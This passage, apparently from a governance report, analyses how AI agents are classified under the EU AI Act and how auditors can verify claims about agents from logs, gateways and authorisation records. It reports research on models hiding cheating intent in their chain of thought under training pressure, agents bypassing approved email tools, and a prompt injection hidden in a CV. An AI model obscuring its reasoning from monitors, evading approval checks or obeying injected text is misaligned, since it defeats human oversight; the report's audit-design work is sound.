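Most of the agents in this report would become high-risk, if at all, through Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Annex III lists particular uses within each area, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so working in one of these areas is not enough to make an agent high-risk. Recruiting people is a listed use, but a tool that books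 desks or suggests flights for business trips falls outside the list, even if the same personnel department runs it.

The provider must judge the agent's intended purpose before anyone uses it. According to the Commission, human involvement does not affect whether that purpose falls under Annex III, because a person's approval does not change what the system is for. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight to argue that its agent is not high-risk. If an employer requires a recruiter to approve every step, the agent is less autonomous, but its legal status does not change.

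One of the Commission's examples shows why this is sensible. A background-check tool labels each job applicant as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but an employer with many applicants may reject those labelled high risk before the caseworker opens their files.

Providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent into parts, because the draft guidelines treat linked systems as one. Suppose one agent extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the job description, and a third invites the best matches. Together they select candidates, even though each might look like a minor tool. The European Commission explicitly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

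A later paragraph of the draft excludes parts of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems" from the exemption without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Taken literally, this would make an interview scheduler high-risk just because it consists of several linked agents. But the Commission itself considers interview scheduling exempt, so it probably meant the condition to apply here too.

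### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts four kinds of task from the Annex III route. An agent needs to fit only one, and the provider does not have to show separately that the remaining risk is low. Because the exemption limits rules that protect fundamental rights, the European Commission wants providers to read it narrowly. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | An example that qualifies | An example that does not |
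|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as more or less useful to the decision |
| Improving finished human work | Polishing the language of a manager's completed promotion report | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
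| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official references to the relevant law | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

Human involvement can matter here only as evidence of how limited the agent's task is. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. This is generous, since a summary that leaves out a diagnosis could change the outcome, and an official with a long queue may read nothing else. An auditor would want to know how often officials open the full reports.

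An agent that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without evaluating them. The person profiled does not have to be the person the decision is about. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. That task could qualify for the exemption, but the tool is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

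Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. A sales agent that predicts which customers will buy a product profiles them, but ordinary marketing is not an Annex III use, so the agent does not need an exemption.

### Documenting a claimed exemption

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) needs no outside approval. It must document its assessment before it markets the agent or puts it into service, and register the agent in an EU database. Under the European Commission's draft, the assessment should describe:

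- the agent's intended purpose;
- why that purpose falls under Annex III;
- which exemption applies, and why;
- why the agent does not profile people.

The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration duty. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that Parliament and Council both restored it but reduced the information providers must enter. The European Union's amending regulation cites market surveillance and public accountability as reasons for keeping the register. National authorities can also request the full assessment. If they find that a provider misclassified an agent, they can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine it if it misclassified the agent to avoid those rules.

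This assessment would be useful in an agency audit because an exemption depends on a claim about the limits of what an agent does. If a provider claims that its agent only schedules interviews, an auditor can check whether the agent can also access CVs or change a candidate's status. But the provider's duty is to give the assessment to authorities, so a deployer can look up the exemption in the database but would need the provider's cooperation to see the reasoning behind it.

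### The intended purpose of a general-purpose agent

Intended purpose is fairly easy to establish for a product that only ranks CVs, but much harder for a browser agent, which reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The user sets the goal after buying the agent, which uses the same tools whether it is booking a train or rejecting a tenant. The Act requires the provider to classify the agent before the first sale, even though the provider cannot list every task in advance.

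To determine a system's intended purpose, the European Commission looks at how the provider presents it in materials such as instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documentation. If these materials describe the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

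A disclaimer alone does not keep an agent out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials promote a high-risk use. For example, a provider might forbid using the agent for hiring decisions in its terms of service while its website shows the agent producing a shortlist of applicants. The provider would have to describe the agent's limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

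Without such a rule, any provider could add one sentence to its terms and keep selling to personnel departments. Still, a provider could challenge the Commission's reading in court. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and a provider that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose. The Commission blurs this distinction by using foreseeability to help decide what the intended purpose is.

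The rule may also be easier to satisfy than it appears, because it concerns the provider's descriptions of the agent, and the draft's general principles do not require the provider to block excluded uses. A provider could rule out hiring in all its materials and still sell an agent that ranks job applicants on request. An auditor should therefore test whether the agent refuses such requests, and whether the refusal comes from the model or from the software around it.

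### A recruitment agent

Suppose the recruitment agent introduced earlier, which screens and ranks CVs, now also sends the rejections itself. It is high-risk because it evaluates candidates. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended to do that or to analyse and filter job applications. In its employment examples, the European Commission classes a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. Rating people's suitability for a job from their personal data is also profiling, so the provider cannot claim an exemption.

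The agent would be less autonomous if a recruiter wrote and sent the rejections, but it would still be high-risk. If recruiters chose whom to reject and the agent only sent the letters, it would probably be exempt because it would be performing only a narrow procedural task. The Commission exempts tools that acknowledge applications, check professional licences against an official register, or schedule interviews. But if an agent that schedules interviews also ranks the candidates, the scheduling is part of a high-risk system.

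Two tools that use the same technique to compare a CV with job descriptions can be classified differently. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, who runs it and alone sees the results, is outside Annex III. A tool that an employment agency's caseworkers use to decide which vacancies to show that jobseeker is high-risk because, unlike the first, it controls access to jobs.

### A browser agent used for screening

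Suppose a letting agency buys a general browser agent and tells it to screen applicants for a flat. Annex III does not list tenant screening as such. It does list evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit scores, and the European Commission includes scores used to decide who gets access to housing. The agency's exact request therefore matters:

- Ranking applicants by how reliably they would pay the rent is an assessment of creditworthiness, and so an Annex III use.
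- Checking payslips for signs of forgery falls under an exception for detecting financial fraud.
- Sorting applicants by the date on which they want to move in involves no credit assessment.

Screening job applicants is simpler, because evaluating candidates is itself a listed use.

Whether the agent was high-risk when the agency bought it depends on how the provider presented it, not on any of these requests. If the provider sold it as an assistant for any task on the web, without consistent exclusions, under the Commission's draft it would be high-risk from the start, even for customers who use it only to book trains. The compliance burden may be lighter than that classification suggests, because in its discussion of credit scoring the Commission would limit the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose.

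If the provider had excluded both kinds of screening throughout its materials, the agent would not be high-risk as sold. A letting agency that gave it a high-risk purpose could become its provider under Article 25. It is less clear whether a single instruction typed into the agent changes its intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### A coding agent with access to servers

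A coding agent is normally not high-risk, because writing and deploying software is not an Annex III use. This holds however long the agent runs unattended and whatever it can do to a company's servers. With server access, it could delete a customer database or take a payment service offline, which is more immediate damage than a CV-ranking tool can do.

The exception most likely to apply concerns critical infrastructure. Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres. Under the European Commission's narrow interpretation, the system must be intended for an operator that a member state has designated as critical, and it must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but systems that manage fault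 reports, predict network load or are used solely for cybersecurity are not.

The classification therefore depends on whether the provider intends the agent to perform a safety function, regardless of the agent's server access. A coding agent that keeps a cloud company's software running would usually not count as high-risk, even though its failure could interrupt services that hospitals depend on. For someone concerned about what agents can do, this is one of the largest gaps in the classification.

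The agent could also become high-risk, regardless of the servers, if its provider added a feature that scores each programmer's work and sends the scores to managers. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers. The Commission would not apply it to a tool that points out possible mistakes only to the worker concerned.

### Nine kinds of agent

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by what they do. They argue that a provider's duties depend on the agent's domain, the type of external action it takes and whose rights that action affects. They also argue that a provider can learn little about its duties from an agent's internal architecture, because the vast majority of agents share the same design, a language model that calls tools.

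The table shows six of the nine categories. The first three columns condense their taxonomy, and the last gives a purpose that would make each agent high-risk under Annex III.

| Agent | Typical actions | Rules that may apply | A high-risk purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Looks up orders, issues refunds | Article 50 on transparency, data protection law | Deciding whether customers qualify for credit |
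| Recruitment | Ranks CVs, books interviews | High-risk duties, data protection law | Evaluating candidates |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Article 50, the Cyber Resilience Act for code in digital products | Scoring programmers for their managers |
| Finance | Matches invoices to orders, triggers payments | Data protection law, financial rules for investment advice | Assessing a person's creditworthiness |
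| Sales | Finds likely buyers, runs advertising campaigns | Article 50, data protection and online privacy law | Targeting job advertisements at particular people |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Article 50, copyright law | Helping judges research the facts and the law |

The duties that apply to an agent can change even when its model and tools stay the same. A sales agent might use the same advertising account to place advertisements for shoes one week and for warehouse jobs the next. If its provider markets it for targeted recruitment advertising, it needs all the high-risk safeguards.

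Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider should begin by listing its agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An agency audit would need the same list, but the list does not settle whether the agent is high-risk, because the same action can serve different purposes. An agent that emails a candidate may be confirming an interview time or acting on its own ranking of candidates. Nannini and colleagues' taxonomy treats all recruitment agents as high-risk, while the Commission would exempt one that only handles scheduling.

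### High agency and high risk

An agent's degree of agency is a poor guide to whether it is high-risk. The invoice agent from the previous section is not high-risk as long as it only pays invoices, even if nobody approves the payments. Even an agent that decides which companies deserve credit falls outside Annex III, because the credit provision applies only to natural persons.

A system with very little agency can be high-risk. One of the European Commission's examples uses cameras and sensors to measure the eyesight and reaction speed of people applying to be pilots, then compares the results with fixed thresholds. It has no goals to plan for and no tools to act with, but it is high-risk because its results determine who is eligible for the job. Another example is a chatbot that answers a benefits official's legal questions about a particular applicant and leaves the final decision to the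 official.

There are reasons to ignore agency when deciding whether a system is high-risk. Someone can lose a job or a home because of a wrong score even if a person approves the decision. Before sale, a provider can judge a product's purpose more easily than its behaviour. A rule that considered human approval would also encourage employers to add a token approval step.

The drawback is that some of the most autonomous agents fall outside most of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of its substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which do not necessarily include agents. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, calls it an open question whether agents qualify as high-risk, but expects that in many cases they will. Both views are compatible with the Commission's draft,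 because whether an agent is high-risk depends heavily on how providers describe general-purpose agents.

Agency can still affect classification indirectly. An agent that can carry out a whole hiring process is harder to describe as performing a narrow procedural task than a tool that only converts file formats. Broad capabilities also make more high-risk uses feasible and foreseeable, which counts against a provider that has left the agent's purpose open. However, removing an approval step does not make an agent high-risk, while adding a feature that ranks job applicants can, even if a person approves every result.

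## Which records can prove a claim about an agent

A provider that relies on the exemption for minor tasks must make a claim about its agent, such as that it only schedules interviews. Sales material and contracts contain many more claims, such as that a person approves every external email, that the agent never rejects a candidate on its own, or that the log is complete. Whether an auditor can check a claim depends on its wording and on which records exist.

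An audit in this sense checks a specific statement against evidence and reaches a verdict. An evaluation measures how a system performs on a chosen set of tests. Monitoring means following a system during use so that someone can step in when something goes wrong. A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.

Evaluations, monitoring and safety cases can all supply evidence for an audit, but they support different claims. An agent may wait for approval in all 500 test runs and still send an unapproved email after deployment. If the monitoring software raises no alarm, that may mean nothing went wrong, or that the alarm did not cover emails.

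### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the agent should follow, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
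- the decision rule, which fixes what findings lead to what verdict.

An auditor cannot check the claim "our agent is safe" against logs until "safe" is defined. Defining it in advance also prevents the operator from changing the claim after an unfavorable email is found.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action violated the policy. For example, one email that violated the policy is enough to contradict a claim about a whole month of emails. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

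The approach comes from accounting. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of past financial information. Before accepting one, a practitioner must consider whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. In the version for agents, the criteria come from the policy and the evidence from the logs.

Zhao and colleagues leave out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, all of which a professional audit would address, so their verdicts are stricter than an accountant's would be. One unapproved email among 10,000 contradicts the claim, even if its content was trivial. An auditor who wanted to allow trivial exceptions would have to write a tolerance into the policy or the decision rule beforehand.

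### The email case

Zhao and colleagues work through one claim in detail. In their example, a firm has an agent that reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues invented the records for teaching, so the case illustrates the method but does not show how often agents break such rules.

The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under this policy, each such email must fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorisation server, software separate from the agent. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent, and the grant must list the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes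 if the file does.

The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who had read only the firm's statement might not expect either difference, so an auditor should report both along with the verdict.

The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each produce a log relevant to the claim. Every external email must pass through the gateway. The case then covers five states of the evidence.

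With access to the agent's settings but no logs, the auditor can see that an approval step is switched on and that the email tool can send to any domain, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. This is useful to know, but settings don't record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

Three logs agree about an email labelled tx-19. The agent's log lists grant g-5531 for the email. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, and the hash it computed independently matches. This email met the policy, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March.

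The agent's log for tx-23, an email to a press address, shows that someone confirmed the email in the agent's chat window, but it does not refer to a grant. The gateway recorded the delivery. The authorisation server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant that covers the email. These records contradict the claim about March.

Zhao and colleagues base this verdict on policy P-7, even though somebody apparently did click "yes". They point out that a draft standard for agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a similar rule, under which confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The verdict doesn't show that the user objected to the email. The firm broke a stricter rule than the one it advertised, so its original statement could even be true of tx-23 in ordinary language.

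For email tx-31, the agent's log contains neither a grant nor a correlation identifier, the reference number that would let an auditor match entries across logs. The firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

The agent's log has valid signatures and lists three emails, but the email gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. No grant matches the fourth email, but the auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent it, so this case is also undecidable.

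Under these verdicts, an operator with something to hide would do better to lose a log than to produce it. Zhao and colleagues raise the question of whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. Treating a missing record as proof would be a mistake, but a buyer could make the operator responsible for gaps in its logs by writing into the contract that an undecidable claim has the same consequences as a contradicted one.

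### An independent record

Financial auditors have long tested whether a company's books are complete by starting from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties. An agent's actions are often recorded only in a log written by the agent or the software that runs it, so an auditor has no outside source to start from.

Zhao and colleagues prove that such a log can never support the claim on its own. If two possible histories of March would leave the same records, but the claim is true in only one of them, an auditor who sees only those records must give the same verdict for both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of the histories, so the verdict must be "undecidable". For any history in which every email had a grant, there is another possible history with one additional email that had no grant and that the agent left out of its log. The log is the same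 in both, but the claim is false in the second.

The proof assumes that the operator's side may omit actions from its records but never invents them, and that independent writers record accurately. If the agent's log could also contain invented entries, it still could not support the claim. But the verdict on tx-23 would become less certain, because the gateway shows that the email was sent, but only the agent's own log entry attributes it to the agent.

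Experiments with real agent software support the same conclusion. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents. In all of them, the record was written only by the harness, the software that drives the model and carries out its tool calls. The researchers also ran fourteen tasks on five harnesses, then had AI models from three vendors and a panel of people answer questions about the runs from the records. Readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. The two readers best at naming faults could not tell what a harness had left out.

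Dai and colleagues made the harness's record checkable by keeping a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. They checked each record against the other to find omissions as well as additions. According to Zhao and colleagues, a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 omissions and fabrications that Dai's team had planted.

What the second writer can record depends on where it is placed. A ledger between harness and model records what the model requested, while a mail gateway records the emails that left the firm's network. The gateway is more useful for the email claim, provided that every email has to pass through it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that an agent that can write code could write its own function for sending email and bypass the approved tool. An auditor would need to confirm that the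 firm's network blocks any other route for outgoing email.

### Authorisation for the exact action

A record of approval can prove that a person authorised an agent's action only if the approval covers the details that determine what the action does, such as the recipient and attachment of an email, or the payee and amount of a transfer. If someone approved "sending the documents" and the agent chose the recipient afterwards, the record is weak evidence that the person approved sending them to that recipient. The record also has to be one that the agent does not write.

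Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for authorising each tool call separately instead of authorising the agent once at the start. An agent usually holds valid credentials for everything it might need to do, so a valid credential proves little about whether a particular action was authorised. Suppose a CV contains hidden text telling a recruitment agent to forward the other applications to an outside address. The agent may have technical permission to send the email even though neither the recruiter nor the employer authorised it.

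Checking each action separately still misses some violations. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, reading a database and sending an external email are each harmless, but in sequence they may leak confidential data. Proving a claim that "no confidential data leaves the firm" therefore requires records that connect each action with the earlier steps of the same task, including steps by other agents. Even a precise grant of permission does not show whether the person who approved it understood it, which is a question about human oversight.

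### Completeness and integrity

Vendors often offer "tamper-proof logs", which usually rely on a hash chain. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Digital signatures show who wrote the entries. If an outside party holds a checkpoint, a copy of the chain's latest hash, the operator cannot rebuild the chain without being detected.

These measures protect only entries that exist, so the signed log in the last state of the case passed verification even though the agent had never recorded an email. A hash chain over the harness's own log also detected none of the 28 changes that Dai and colleagues planted.

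Zhao and colleagues use "integrity" to mean protection against changes, but the draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines it as the "property of accuracy and completeness". If a provider truthfully advertises integrity in the first sense, a buyer could reasonably understand it to mean that the records are accurate and complete.

### Other common claims

The method also works for claims that have nothing to do with approval. The table condenses five further examples from Zhao and colleagues.

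| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one in the documentation | Matching versions of the model, the tool definitions and the controls around them in the run records | Whether documentation of the model also covers those controls |
| The log contains every external action | A two-way match with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
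| The agent follows a stated policy | The policy version that applied, checked against the action and approval records | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and a checkpoint held by another party, plus an independent record | Events that no second record covers |
| An evaluation shows that the agent detects excessive permissions | The exact version tested, a repeat of the test, and results for each data source next to a trivial baseline | Whether the result holds in a new workplace |

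The last row needs explaining because a good score can mean very little. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark scores methods for spotting agents with more permissions than their tasks need. They reran it on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both misses and false alarms. A set of rules based on security guidance scored 0.654 overall, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. On two of the six sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything, and on another, a method that looked only at the order of the entries got a perfect score. A buyer who saw only the 0.654 would not know about these other results.

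To be auditable, the claim that the recruitment agent never rejects a candidate on its own would have to say which actions count as a rejection. The employer could route all rejection emails through a gateway and require a recruiter's approval for each. But an agent can also reject someone without sending an email, by changing a status in the applicant database or by ranking them so low that nobody opens their file. If the claim covers low rankings, proving it would also require a record of which files the recruiters opened.

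### What the Act requires an agent to record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which it may undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change after marketing that affects its compliance or intended purpose;
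- helping the provider follow the system's performance after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview from the German engineering association, summarises them: when each use started and ended, which reference database the system used, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the results. There is no such list for a recruitment agent, so its provider must decide which events serve the three purposes. Article 12 does not specifically require the log to show who approved a rejection or what that person approved.

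Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to each keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. The Act's disclosure rules determine who may demand to see the logs.

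Six months may be too short if a rejected candidate learns only a year later that the agent ranked applicants unfairly. The articles also cover only logs that the AI system generates. In the email case, the most valuable evidence came from the mail gateway and the authorisation server, and it is debatable whether either is part of the AI system. A deployer could therefore keep every log the Act requires without having the evidence needed to settle the claim.

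Zhao and colleagues also point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. This is less of a defect than it sounds, because the article has to cover medical scanners and exam-marking software as well as agents, and a fixed list would suit few of them. EU product law usually leaves such detail to technical standards.

### The logging standards

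An international standard and a European standard on logging are in preparation. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical groundwork, while the European standard maps it to the Act, and that a presumption of compliance would rest on this mapping.

The international standard for logging events in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* summary says the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging, for use with a risk management system. The 2025 draft, as VDE describes it, calls for logging during routine operation, during automated checks and when people intervene. It also calls for details of errors and the system's response, such as retrying or alerting a user. It does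 not require a fixed format.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is a draft. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, submitted it for public comment on 28 May 2026. CEN lists the publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk duties start to apply to recruitment agents. Following the standard brings no presumption of compliance until the Official Journal cites it.

prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging. In the January 2026 drafts that Nannini and colleagues used, it also covered transparency and human oversight, so older descriptions of it can be misleading. The listing for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, shows human oversight as a separate Part 3.

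Several provisions of the May draft would help an auditor. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to happen, so a missing approval could count as an event. Providers would have to keep reassessing which events to log. If a possible harm is irreversible, they would have to keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take far longer than six months. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, so this retention rule could matter for hiring.

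The draft uses a narrower idea of traceability than an auditor might want: being able to reconstruct enough from the system's automatically generated logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Both checks are useful, and the first is much the same as the documentation claim in the table above. But the reconstruction starts from the AI system's own logs, a weakness that an independent record is meant to overcome.

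### What an agent's log would need to contain

An agent's log is useful to an auditor if another system's records can confirm it. The fields below combine Zhao and colleagues' sample entries with the parts of a tool call that Surapani and colleagues identify. They also include the links between steps that are needed for Kaptein and colleagues' examples. The illustrations are for a rejection email from the recruitment agent.

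| Field | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Time, and a reference number that other logs share | 10:02:14 on 4 June, reference 8841 |
| Versions of the model, tools and controls | Agent 2.4, with approval required for rejections |
| Who the agent is acting for, and through which other agents | A named recruiter, through the ranking agent |
| Operation and target | Send an email through the company's mail server |
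| Details that determine the effect | The candidate's address and a hash of the message |
| Permission | The grant, who issued it, and what it covers |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and for which recipient and message |
| Origin of the request | The recruiter's instruction, as opposed to text in a CV |
| Earlier steps in the task | Opened the candidate's file, ranked 40 CVs |
| Result | Delivered, blocked, failed or retried |

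The row for the details that determine the effect is easy to overlook. The IETF draft on agent authorisation lists seven minimum fields for audit records. Zhao and colleagues note that these include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. An auditor could use a log that met only this minimum to confirm that the agent had sent an email under a valid permission, but not that the email went to the right person.

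The mail gateway and the authorisation server need to record far fewer fields. For the email claim, the gateway must record the time, the sender, the recipient, the hash and the shared reference number. If it also records which program sent the email, an auditor can tell the agent from a person using the same account.

### Cost, trade secrets and data protection

Operators will probably spend more on rebuilding an existing agent than on checking its records. Rebuilding would route every action with real consequences, such as an email, a payment or a change to a candidate's status, through a gateway. Only these actions need a second record. Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take anything from a handful of steps to thousands for a single task, and nobody could read thousands of entries. But most of the checking is matching, which ordinary software can do once the logs share a reference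 number. The cost of the checks is unknown, because Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a working agent.

Protecting trade secrets need not prevent an audit. To check the email claim, an auditor needs the recipients, hashes, grants and times, but not the model's weights, the developer's instructions or the text of the emails. To check a claim about versions, the auditor needs only identifiers. Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle to checking claims about why an agent did something, such as whether it ranked candidates by lawful criteria, because the auditor may need access to the instructions and the model.

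Data protection is the most difficult of the three. A recruitment agent's log contains candidates' names and outcomes. It also records what each recruiter approved and when, which an employer could use to monitor its staff. Zhao and colleagues would limit the record of approvals to the fields that the decision rule requires, and restrict who can see it and for how long. According to VDE's summary of the draft ISO/IEC 24970, only logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes should go into long-term storage, and outsiders would have to guarantee confidentiality and eventual deletion to receive them.

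Hashing reduces the amount of personal data in a log but does not make the log anonymous, because anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash each one and look for matches. A keyed hash is safer because it also requires a secret key. An auditor can still match entries across two logs if both systems use the same key, but the operator would have to keep that key out of the agent's reach.

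### Whether a model's written reasoning is evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. If the recruitment agent's reasoning includes "the recruiter is slow today, so I will send this without waiting", an auditor would want to see it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model to check the reasoning of another, o3-mini, for signs of cheating on programming tasks. They found that this could work far better than checking only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

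Training can change what a model writes more than it changes what the model does. Baker and colleagues also tried penalising a model during training when its reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong pressure, the model learned to write reasoning that hid its intentions, and it still cheated at a significant rate. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would see an improvement but miss much of the remaining cheating. The researchers therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought during training.

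Reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that its value for detecting misbehaviour may not survive changes in training methods, data or model size. There are already signs of this. A LessWrong post, *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes OpenAI's Astra as much better than the earlier Sol at completing tasks without writing any reasoning, and at controlling the reasoning it does write. The post quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

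A model's reasoning can be hard to interpret even when nobody has penalised it. One theme of *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is that the reason a model gives for an action often fits several incompatible explanations. Schoen also describes a private shorthand in which ordinary words such as "vantage" and "marinade" appear increasingly often as training continues, so a reader can't take sentences that use it at face value.

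Written reasoning is therefore best used as a lead. If the agent mentions skipping an approval, an auditor has good reason to search the gateway's log for the email, and can then use that log and the authorisation server's to establish whether the agent broke the rule. If the agent mentions nothing of the kind, it may still have broken the rule. An auditor could ask the provider whether training ever penalised the model's reasoning, but the provider might not know, because a penalty could also reach the reasoning by accident.

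## Checking human oversight of an agent

The Act requires people to be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, so an auditor has to find out what the overseers notice and what they do about it, as well as whether an approval step exists. For example, an auditor can use a log to prove that a recruiter approved a rejection before the agent sent it, but not that the recruiter opened the application or would have noticed if the agent had mixed up two candidates.

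### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight an agent needs. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

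- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before the deployer acts on it. It contains no such rule for recruitment, so it does not specifically require a person to approve each rejection.

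The provider has a general duty to make effective oversight possible. For automation bias, it only has to make overseers aware of the problem, and a warning on the screen might be enough for that. But if the provider's own tests showed that recruiters ignored the warning, it would struggle to argue that it had met the general duty.

Under Article 26, an employer that deploys an agent must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the agent as the instructions describe, and suspend its use if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 13, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the instructions to describe the provider's oversight measures. Because deployers have to follow those instructions, Gardhouse and colleagues'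 conclusion that they do not have to implement the measures seems too strong. Vague instructions are more likely to be the weak point. If the provider writes only "review results regularly", an employer can comply with very little effort.

### Before, during and after an action

Article 14 leaves open whether a person approves an agent's actions in advance, supervises the agent as it works, or reviews what it did afterwards.

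Approval in advance can prevent a harmful action, but the agent has to wait for an answer. Under supervision, the agent keeps working while someone watches and can interrupt, which helps only if problems develop slowly enough for that person to react. Review afterwards comes too late for the first person harmed, but it can reveal patterns. A recruiter who looks at a month of results may find that the agent ranks people with career breaks lower, which would be hard to see in any single application.

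The power to reverse an output is also less useful in some cases than in others. For example, an employer can withdraw a mistaken rejection, but the candidate may already have taken another job.

### Whether agents conflict with Article 14

Some critics think that agents and Article 14 are fundamentally at odds. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents are valuable because they need less human involvement.
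2. Effective oversight requires people to pay attention to consequential actions.
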